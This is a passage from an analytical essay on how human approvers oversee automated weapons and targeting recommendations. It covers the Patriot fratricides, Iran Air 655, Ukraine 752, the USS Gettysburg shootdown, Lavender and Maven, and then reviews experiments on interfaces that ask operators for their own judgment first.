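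The count of 11 engagements also leaves out every wrong recommendation that crews refused. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If that is right, crews or the system's other safeguards dismissed nearly all of them, which suggests much better performance than two errors in 11. But many false tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide, or may never have threatened anything the batteries were defending. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what its operators saw.

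Without cases that ended well, it is also hard to tell which contributing factors mattered. The British board listed eight, including firing doctrine and crew training. All US batteries had similar doctrine and training, and most shot down no friendly aircraft. Those factors may have been necessary for the accidents, but they can't explain why this crew fired and others did not. The silent transponder and the battery's isolation are more likely explanations because they were more specific to that night.

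Hawley's conclusions about what crews believed have a similar problem. His team read the inquiry reports, interviewed knowledgeable people and watched Patriot training. Vane wanted to know how the Army had come to have such accidents, so the team chose not to go through each operator's actions step by step. Their work is good evidence that Patriot's culture encouraged trust in the system, but weaker evidence of what any particular operator thought when the symbol appeared.

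The day after White's death, Echo Battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, according to Riggs. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. In signal detection terms, the crew's criterion had become much stricter, but nothing suggests that their sensitivity had improved, so they would probably have held fire against real missiles too.

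## Other mistaken shootdowns: Iran Air 655, Ukraine International 752 and USS Gettysburg

Both Patriot shootdowns began with a wrong classification that the crew accepted, but approvers can also fail without trusting a machine too much. In 1988 a US warship's crew shot down an airliner, Iran Air 655, while the ship's combat system was recording accurate data about the aircraft.

### What Aegis recorded about Iran Air 655

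On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military and airlines shared. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew, controls the missiles and records its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The report includes comments by senior officers who reviewed the team's work.

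| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Only Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code the Navy linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude near launch | About 13,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from the center | Veering off its route into an attack position |

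The crew's figures for the airliner's altitude and speed come from a message the ship sent after the shootdown. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell, about half a minute after the first missile hit. At least one crew member seems to have remembered that figure as part of an attack. But the captain, Will Rogers, heard reports of a descent before he fired.

### A signal from the wrong aircraft

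The report of an F-14 came from the operator responsible for identifying aircraft. He had a separate indicator that displayed transponder replies from an area he selected. He placed that area over the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds, but it did not move with the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions made signals travel unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the ship's query. Fogarty concluded that the operator had attributed such a reply to the airliner. When he announced a possible F-14, a second operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only the ordinary Mode III reply. He remained convinced that it was an F-14.

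The coordinator then reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out the aircraft's distance and others taken it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself. A distance shrinking from 15 miles to nine could sound like a descent from 15,000 feet to 9,000. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

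Rogers's chief adviser on air defense passed the reports to him without checking his own console. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he knew to be reliable. This resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, except that he relied on people, and the contrary evidence was in the machine.

Rogers seldom read the consoles himself, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had the power to refuse, since he had already turned down his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles, but he was too occupied to check the reports.

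### Did the system identify an airliner?

Kahn and colleagues cite the Iran Air 655 shootdown as a case in which the system correctly identified an airliner. The inquiry found that the system's data were accurate, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

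Crew members entered the labels. One operator marked the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after takeoff, and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the large screens that Rogers and his advisers used. The screens displayed the mistaken F-14 label as if it were the system's own data.

The data also did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. Iranian military aircraft used every transponder mode and sometimes followed civilian routes. Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, so an operator who checked the airline schedule when the track appeared found no match. The steady climb was better evidence against an attack, but Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship within the next nine miles. The crew misread or ignored data consistent with an airliner, rather than overriding a correct identification.

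Trust in Aegis still played a part. Rogers had asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the commander of US naval forces in the Gulf, to agree to the engagement. Less had no live data link to check the track. According to the inquiry, he agreed partly because of his confidence in Rogers and Aegis. The system's reputation thus added credibility to a report that its own data contradicted.

### Whether the errors changed the outcome

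The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired even without the F-14 label, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Nobody can settle this from the tapes, because they did not record what Rogers and his adviser called up on their own consoles.

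The unanswered warnings were weaker evidence of hostility than they seemed. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A crew that learned from those encounters would expect an aircraft it challenged to be military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

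An officer on the Vincennes stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew thought it was an airliner carrying pilgrims, and its captain judged that it was no threat. This is evidence that trained sailors could interpret the data correctly. But the captain of the Sides had an easier judgment to make, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and his ship was not in a gun battle.

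The displays made the altitude harder to check. The large screens could not show it in real time, so Rogers would have had to look at a separate readout. Crowe recommended putting vital data on the large screens so that commanders would not have to shift their attention between displays. The defense secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty nevertheless wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed". Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that such verdicts define failure too narrowly, because software can meet every technical requirement and still not give users what they need. The altitude display supports his point, but it does not explain why two men who had the correct altitude on their consoles did not use it.

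### Ukraine International 752

An operator can also read a display correctly and still be wrong because someone set up the equipment badly. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran launched ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board.

Two governments published investigations, and both had a stake in the findings. Iran's civil aviation investigators, whose own country's forces had fired, reported in 2021 that the unit had moved and had not correctly realigned its radar with north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport appeared to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command center, but the message did not get through. He received no answer and fired without the approval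 his orders required.

Canada lost dozens of citizens in the shootdown, and a Canadian government team also concluded in 2021 that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target and acted without approval. The team found no evidence of a planned attack, but it called Iran's account misleading and blamed senior officials for the conditions that led to the shootdown. It could not question the operator, so it could not independently establish what he saw.

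The Revolutionary Guards general responsible for the unit said days afterward that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The general had an interest in making the decision look hard. Even if he was right, the short time does not explain why the operator treated the lack of an answer as permission. Under approval by consent, a broken link should have prevented the launch.

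If Iran's account is accurate, the operator trusted a wrong heading that he had no easy way to check. Misalignment changes a target's apparent direction but not its speed or height, so those readings might still have given him reason to doubt. The command center could have helped more by comparing the track with civilian traffic.

### Two missiles from USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg also uses Aegis. On the night of December 21, 2024, it was the air defense commander for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier. It shot down one jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

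The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many of its conclusions blacked out. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable. They described weeks of trouble with Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and identities. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF system, which queries transponders, had also failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies or not showing encrypted ones.

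The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF system was failing because the crew had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems.

An IFF system that fails without its users knowing can make a reasonable person badly overconfident. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten friendly aircraft approach for every enemy missile, and that missiles never answer an IFF query. If one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, about 91 percent of silent tracks are missiles. If a fault makes 30 friendly aircraft in 100 appear silent, only 25 percent of silent tracks are missiles. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will give silence the same weight in both cases. The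 Gettysburg's crew relied too much on a machine, but they relied more on the absence of IFF replies than on any recommendation the machine gave.

### How the track became a missile

The crew and the rest of the strike group also knew little about each other's habits. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined the carrier three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too little integrated training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough.

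According to Seck, the carrier's air wing had not circulated its air defense plan to every unit. The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Some radio calls from returning aircraft went unacknowledged. Sailors on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and they tagged the two jets "unknown". The crew then misidentified them as cruise missiles.

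At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer became the first person on its staff to see that something was wrong, noticing friendly symbols on what the group had believed was an enemy missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch could have halted the engagement but did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The captain had consented to fire, but the staff above him could veto the engagement, and it continued because they said nothing.

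Other people may have doubted the track earlier. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives an account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, based on unnamed sources. He writes that one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. After the radar found the jet again, the crew labeled it a missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said by radio that the aircraft was friendly but did not insist.

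Eyer wrote this in early 2025, months before the Navy released its report, and the published accounts of that report do not confirm what these individuals did. He also judged the captain less harshly than the investigators did. He thought hidden software faults had made the shootdown inevitable that night, but also that an operator who spoke up could have prevented it. Navy officials have since confirmed some of the technical background, saying that the IFF problem affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

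### Two captains, judged differently

The Navy treated the two captains differently. Reviewers in 1988 judged Rogers by what he believed at the time, and found his decision prudent because his team had told him that an F-14 was diving toward the ship. Crist issued a letter of censure to the adviser who had passed on the false reports without checking them, but the defense secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

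Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown judged Hodges by all the information available to him. They found that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision was neither responsible nor prudent. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Yet Hodges's identification systems were failing, while Rogers's ship had accurate data on its consoles about the aircraft it shot down.

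The difference makes more sense if Hodges's fault lay earlier. According to TWZ, the investigators concluded that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency. That would make his ignorance partly his own doing. But he had not chosen how little his ship trained with the carrier. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the strike group's total accumulated risk.

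By Jovchevski and colleagues' standard, Rogers's workload may excuse him. A stricter standard would have raised the question of whether he should have glanced at an altitude reading during a gun battle. Workload is a less convincing excuse for his adviser, whose job was to evaluate the aircraft.

### Failing by distrust

These cases don't support a simple rule that approvers trust machines too much. The Vincennes crew had accurate data but believed one another instead. On the Gettysburg, someone probably knew the aircraft's correct identity, but that information did not reach the captain. Both captains had the power to refuse, but neither had a sound basis for deciding when to do so.

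Mistaken shootdowns also reveal little about distrust of a machine's warnings. An approver who rejects a correct warning lets a missile through, so the case appears in different inquiries. Experiments are better suited to finding this error.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

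This evidence is important because the participants were military personnel and the system resembled a real one. But an approver has good reason to demand more evidence when an attack could kill many civilians, so reluctance alone is not an error. Explanations that reduce reluctance may make people more willing to approve without making them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

The shootdowns suggest that general advice about trusting machines would do little good. A warning against trusting the machine might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes adviser needed to look at his console more, and the Gettysburg's crew needed to know which of their systems had failed.

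## Evidence from units and deployed targeting systems

The US Army changed how Patriot crews work after the 2003 shootdowns. Researchers who observed or interviewed these crews provide some evidence about approvers on ordinary days, which accident inquiries can't.

### Patriot crews after 2003

Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army accepting that the Patriot system can be wrong. The Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight to engagement decisions. In 2017 the Air Force still had to authorize every Patriot shot.

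A crew needs experience to interpret what it finds when it questions a classification. The Army cut both the training and the experience level of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley found that it had not fully reversed these cuts by 2017.

Before 2003, training also had the wrong goal, which was to get crews certified for the operational rotation. Soldiers could earn certification by completing rote drills. Hawley thinks such drills make operators as brittle as the software, because both fail in situations they weren't prepared for. He considered the problem only partly corrected.

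Crews still made errors in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, which supports him. However, Hawley does not give the number of tests or errors, so his account can't show whether crews had improved.

Soldiers were more confident. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier ranked eight problems by potential harm to a mission, giving the worst eight points. Incomplete understanding of the system averaged 6.9 points, and automation bias 3.0. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system.

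These answers show that soldiers had heard the warning, but not that they acted on it. When people rank eight problems, one also has to come low, even if they consider all eight serious. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried more about automation bias than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that people who know the system better see the danger more clearly, but their groups were too small to test this.

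Some soldiers dismissed the problem of losing track of the system's mode because training covered it, but the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently did lose track of the mode.

The interviews also showed that crews typically work periods of 12 to 24 hours on deployment but seldom monitor the system for long at home. Drzymala and colleagues conclude that units can't easily train vigilance outside a deployment. A crew may therefore stand its first long watch on deployment, with real missiles involved.

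### Similar weapons in the Army and the Navy

If training and orders shape approval this much, people in two organizations with similar weapons but different training and orders should approve engagements differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems let people identify tracks by hand or leave identification to the software. Both can also recommend engagements for a person to carry out, or fire unless a person intervenes.

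The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because ballistic missiles leave so little time. The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the software is in an autonomous mode. Navy instructors warned in a 1991 training manual that identification equipment can malfunction.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that organizations can build a bias toward the machine or the human into their procedures. They note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong classification. This supports their view because it suggests that the Army's crew training mattered as well as the mode.

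The comparison is weaker evidence that organization determines whether approvers exercise real judgment. The Navy's approach did not prevent the Iran Air 655 shootdown, and the USS Gettysburg shot down a US jet a month after the paper appeared. Without figures for how many engagements each service's crews approved and refused, nobody can say which approach works better. The documents are also old and record what the services taught, not what crews did.

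The services differ in both staffing and attitude. A Patriot engagement control station has a crew of three, only two of whom work directly with the automated system, while a cruiser can assign more people to a track. An Army battery would need more soldiers as well as new doctrine to copy the Navy.

Rules that favor human judgment can also leave little room for it. The Navy's manual tells sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer an identification query. But if time is short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Patriot's software had similarly counted the Tornado's failure to answer as evidence that it was hostile. A sailor who follows the Navy's rule when time is short is no more likely than the software to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

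Delegation involves a similar trade-off. When the Air Force kept authority over all Patriot shots, it gave the power to refuse them to someone outside the battery, who may know more about friendly flights but less about the track. The admiral who agreed to the Iran Air 655 engagement had no live data link to check it with.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

Software also proposes targets for planned attacks. Because the approver faces no incoming threat in these attacks, commanders have much more say over how long a review lasts.

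In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. According to these accounts, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. That check could not catch a man wrongly labeled a militant, and the officers said the system was wrong about one time in ten.

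The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army's and the officers' accounts could both be partly true, since the army may have required an independent examination that officers performed in 20 seconds. The officers may have wanted to expose the practice or distance themselves from it, while the army had legal and diplomatic reasons to deny it.

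If the officer's figures are right, the number of targets did not force him to hurry, since fifty reviews of 20 seconds take about 17 minutes. He may have had many other duties, but he and his superiors may also have seen little value in looking longer.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The main US system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, and marks possible targets with yellow boxes. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, people check the labels that the AI assigns. They can also use Maven to choose a weapon and order the strike.

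Several people handle a planned target. Defense One (2026) describes a process at US Central Command in which a specialist matches targets with munitions and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes. Planners and operations staff then turn the list into orders. Any of them could object, but they could also assume that someone else has checked the target.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The best account of the Pentagon's investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which is based on unnamed officials involved in it. Years earlier, the military had classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. Staff entered it into Maven with that label,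 and it became a recommended target for the first day.

The error was therefore in the data that Maven received. But the officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this, and Palantir said it was not responsible for finding deficiencies in the data. People who take the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence is sound make an omission error, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event.

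Contrary evidence existed. Satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the military base by about 2017, and a 2018 image showed a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main target database.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier press reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that the military's imagery was seven years old. If so, the image on file may already have shown the walls and the pitch. Repeated reviews that start from the same label add little protection, for the same reason that agreement between the Patriot radars was weak evidence in 2003.

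Other checks were missing or optional. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and according to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error. Commanders can also order *target vetting*, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether they did so before the Iran strikes.

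Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now recheck intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it can't correct the official databases. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the system had already caught some anomalies. These checks may also encourage the habit that contributed to the strike, because staff who see Maven flag some errors have more reason to trust it when it flags nothing.

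Maven reviewers may have an advantage over Patriot operators in that they outperform the software they check. Tech Brew cites US military tests, as of 2024, in which human analysts identified objects correctly about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Bainbridge's objection that people must check a machine that does the job better than they do would not apply to a task like this. However, the figures are old for this kind of software, and identifying an object correctly does not establish that it is a lawful target.

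### Minutes per approval

Strike rates give a rough idea of how much time an approver could have had. If k approvers work at any given moment and n targets need approval each day, each approver has 1,440k/n minutes per target, because a day has 1,440 minutes.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Vision of Humanity puts Central Command's total at more than 13,000 by April 9, an average of about 317 a day over 41 days.

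| Period | Targets per day | Minutes each, one approver at a time | Minutes each, ten approvers at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 | 14 |
| After three weeks, high estimate | 500 | 2.9 | 29 |
| After three weeks, low estimate | 300 | 4.8 | 48 |
| Average to April 9 | 317 | 4.5 | 45 |

The table assumes that each target needs one approval on the day of the strike, that approvers work around the clock and do nothing else, and that they never refuse a target or review it twice. Several of these assumptions are certainly wrong. Staff prepared the first day's list in advance, so a single approver who spread 1,000 targets over the previous five days would have had about seven minutes for each. An approver who refused one target for every one approved would have had half the time shown. The result depends most on the number of approvers, which is not public.

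The same arithmetic gives the number of reviewers a given standard would require. If a proper review took 30 minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift. Central Command's one remaining specialist in civilian harm could have spent about 43 seconds on each of those targets in a 12-hour shift.

Maven's supporters argue that it frees people to think. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises, an Army corps with Maven used about 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000.

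These claims don't establish that reviewers now think longer about each target. If the 2,000 people spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they did as much analysis as 60 people would full time. Even if Maven eliminated all the data gathering, 20 people could do only a third as much analysis for the same output. Cukor's percentages are rough, and the older cell probably included people who did other work, so the true ratio could be quite different. But CSIS gives no evidence for its claim that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigor.

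An average review time also does not show how long reviewers spent on a particular target. Reviewers might reasonably spend a minute on a missile launcher in open desert and an hour on a building in a town. At Minab, a few minutes with a recent image might have been enough to catch the wrong label, which even a long review without one might have missed.

### Testimony without counts

Hawley's evidence is the strongest because he watched Patriot crews for decades from inside the organization he criticizes. But he had warned the Army about automatic mode before 2003 and had long argued for better training, so he may have noticed failures more readily than successes. The soldiers in the 2019 interviews judged their own competence for researchers sponsored by the Army.

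The officials who described the Minab investigation had direct knowledge of it, and their account embarrassed their own institution. They could still have had reasons to emphasize software and staffing cuts over the decisions of particular officers. Palantir has a commercial interest in blaming the data.

Official statements tend to leave out the main issue, which is the quality of the human review. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. Someone who approves a target after 20 seconds has also made the final decision, so Cooper's statement can be true whatever the quality of the review.

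No armed force is known to have published how many recommendations its approvers received, how many they refused, and how many of those refusals were right. Even the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Project Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The Pentagon has not released its Minab investigation, so the public does not know how many people looked at the site or how long they spent on it.

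## Trials of interfaces that ask for the operator's judgment first

The staff who reviewed the school building in Minab reportedly started from a database entry that listed it as a military facility. A different interface could have hidden that classification, shown them a recent satellite image and asked them what the building was. They would have seen the classification and the recommendation to strike only after recording an answer.

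A *cognitive forcing function* is a measure that makes people think about a case before accepting a machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. One such function asks for the operator's judgment first, while others delay the machine's advice or hide it until the operator requests it.

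### What committing first could change

Someone who weighed all the evidence perfectly would reach the same decision whether they saw the machine's label first or last. Asking for the operator's judgment first can therefore help only by changing what operators look at or how they interpret it. An operator who has to classify a track before seeing its label must read its speed and height, and does so without the word "missile" already in mind.

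Asking for the operator's judgment first is a remedy for weak automation bias, in which the operator never looks at the evidence. It should do less against the strong form, because an operator can record a first answer and then abandon it. The drone and aircraft identification experiments collected a first answer, and participants abandoned it in roughly 28 to 67 percent of disagreements with the system.

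Recording operators' first answers can help reveal a software fault, even if the operators later abandon those answers. In an invented example, operators alone classify 80 percent of tracks correctly, the software classifies 90 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 percent of tracks. If a fault cuts the software's accuracy to 60 percent, they will disagree about 44 percent. Over 50 tracks, disagreements would rise from about 13 to 22, which a supervisor could spot even if no operator had noticed the fault. But disagreements would rise much less if the fault also misled the operators, as the failing IFF system did on the Gettysburg.

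A request for judgment can also reveal the machine's own classification. If a weapon system requests an assessment only when it would recommend firing, operators will soon learn that the request means "hostile". To keep the operator's first answer independent, the system would also have to request assessments of tracks it classifies as friendly, which adds to the crew's work.

### An adviser that misread the plate

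Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 US adults pictures of meals online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Participants could catch these errors because they could see the picture.

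Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
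| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is an estimate based on the first two. The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without the AI still did much better on those questions. Overall scores hardly changed, because people in the forcing designs also seem to have rejected more good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same criticism of the result.

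Participants followed the AI's wrong suggestions much less often (about 48 instead of 64 percent) but its right ones only slightly less often (about 67 instead of 72 percent), which suggests that they did not simply become more suspicious of it. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to the AI's errors rose from a d′ of about 0.2 to about 0.5. If these estimates are right, that is a real improvement, but participants were still very poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

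The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited the most. Participants who did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong also tended to like and trust the AI less, so an army that chose a display based on crews' preferences might pick one that makes errors harder to catch.

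### Experts who kept their first answer

Experts also follow wrong advice when they see it first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

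Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether experts do better if they record their own judgment before seeing an AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each dog's X-rays showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the X-rays. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise their own.

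The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdicts revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5 percent of those that disagreed with the AI. Their final answers matched the AI's 89 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the group that saw the verdicts immediately.

On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, radiologists who committed to a judgment first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. With so few radiologists, the four-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

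Radiologists who kept their first answer when the AI disagreed were often wrong. The AI was right on 94 percent of all findings, and the radiologists who committed to an answer first were right on 90 percent. Since the two disagreed on about 11 percent, the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements. These radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An engagement approver who has already recorded a judgment may be equally reluctant to call headquarters.

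*First Impressions* (2026) found something similar among people reading product reviews. An AI summary influenced them most when they saw it first, and often had no effect when they had already read other people's reviews. The stakes were trivial, but the pattern suggests that people are influenced more by whichever source they see first.

Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to take longer if they committed to a judgment before seeing the AI's findings, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference. The order mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists confirmed 67 percent of the AI's urgent findings if they saw them immediately and 65 percent if they committed first, a gap of 2 points compared with 11 for other findings. They may have examined the urgent findings more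 carefully, but the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the results.

### Physicians and a failing machine

The radiologists' AI was reliable, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested one that got steadily worse. In the study, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but it was right 90 percent of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60, then 50, and in the last block it was always wrong.

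Half the physicians classified each recording before seeing the AI's classification. The accuracy of their unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. Overall, physicians with the failing AI classified recordings less accurately than this group had unaided, so at least some of those who answered first were abandoning correct classifications.

In the last block, the physicians who committed first ended with 52 percent correct, and those who saw the AI's verdict first ended with 65 percent. A gap that large between two groups of 24 would arise by chance about nine times in 100, so it is weak evidence that committing first does harm and no evidence that it helps. Only six of the 48 physicians said they had noticed the AI getting worse, though 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

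Other results are also disappointing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) found that a debiasing exercise did not make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, although the physicians believed it had worked. That trial did not involve advice from a machine.

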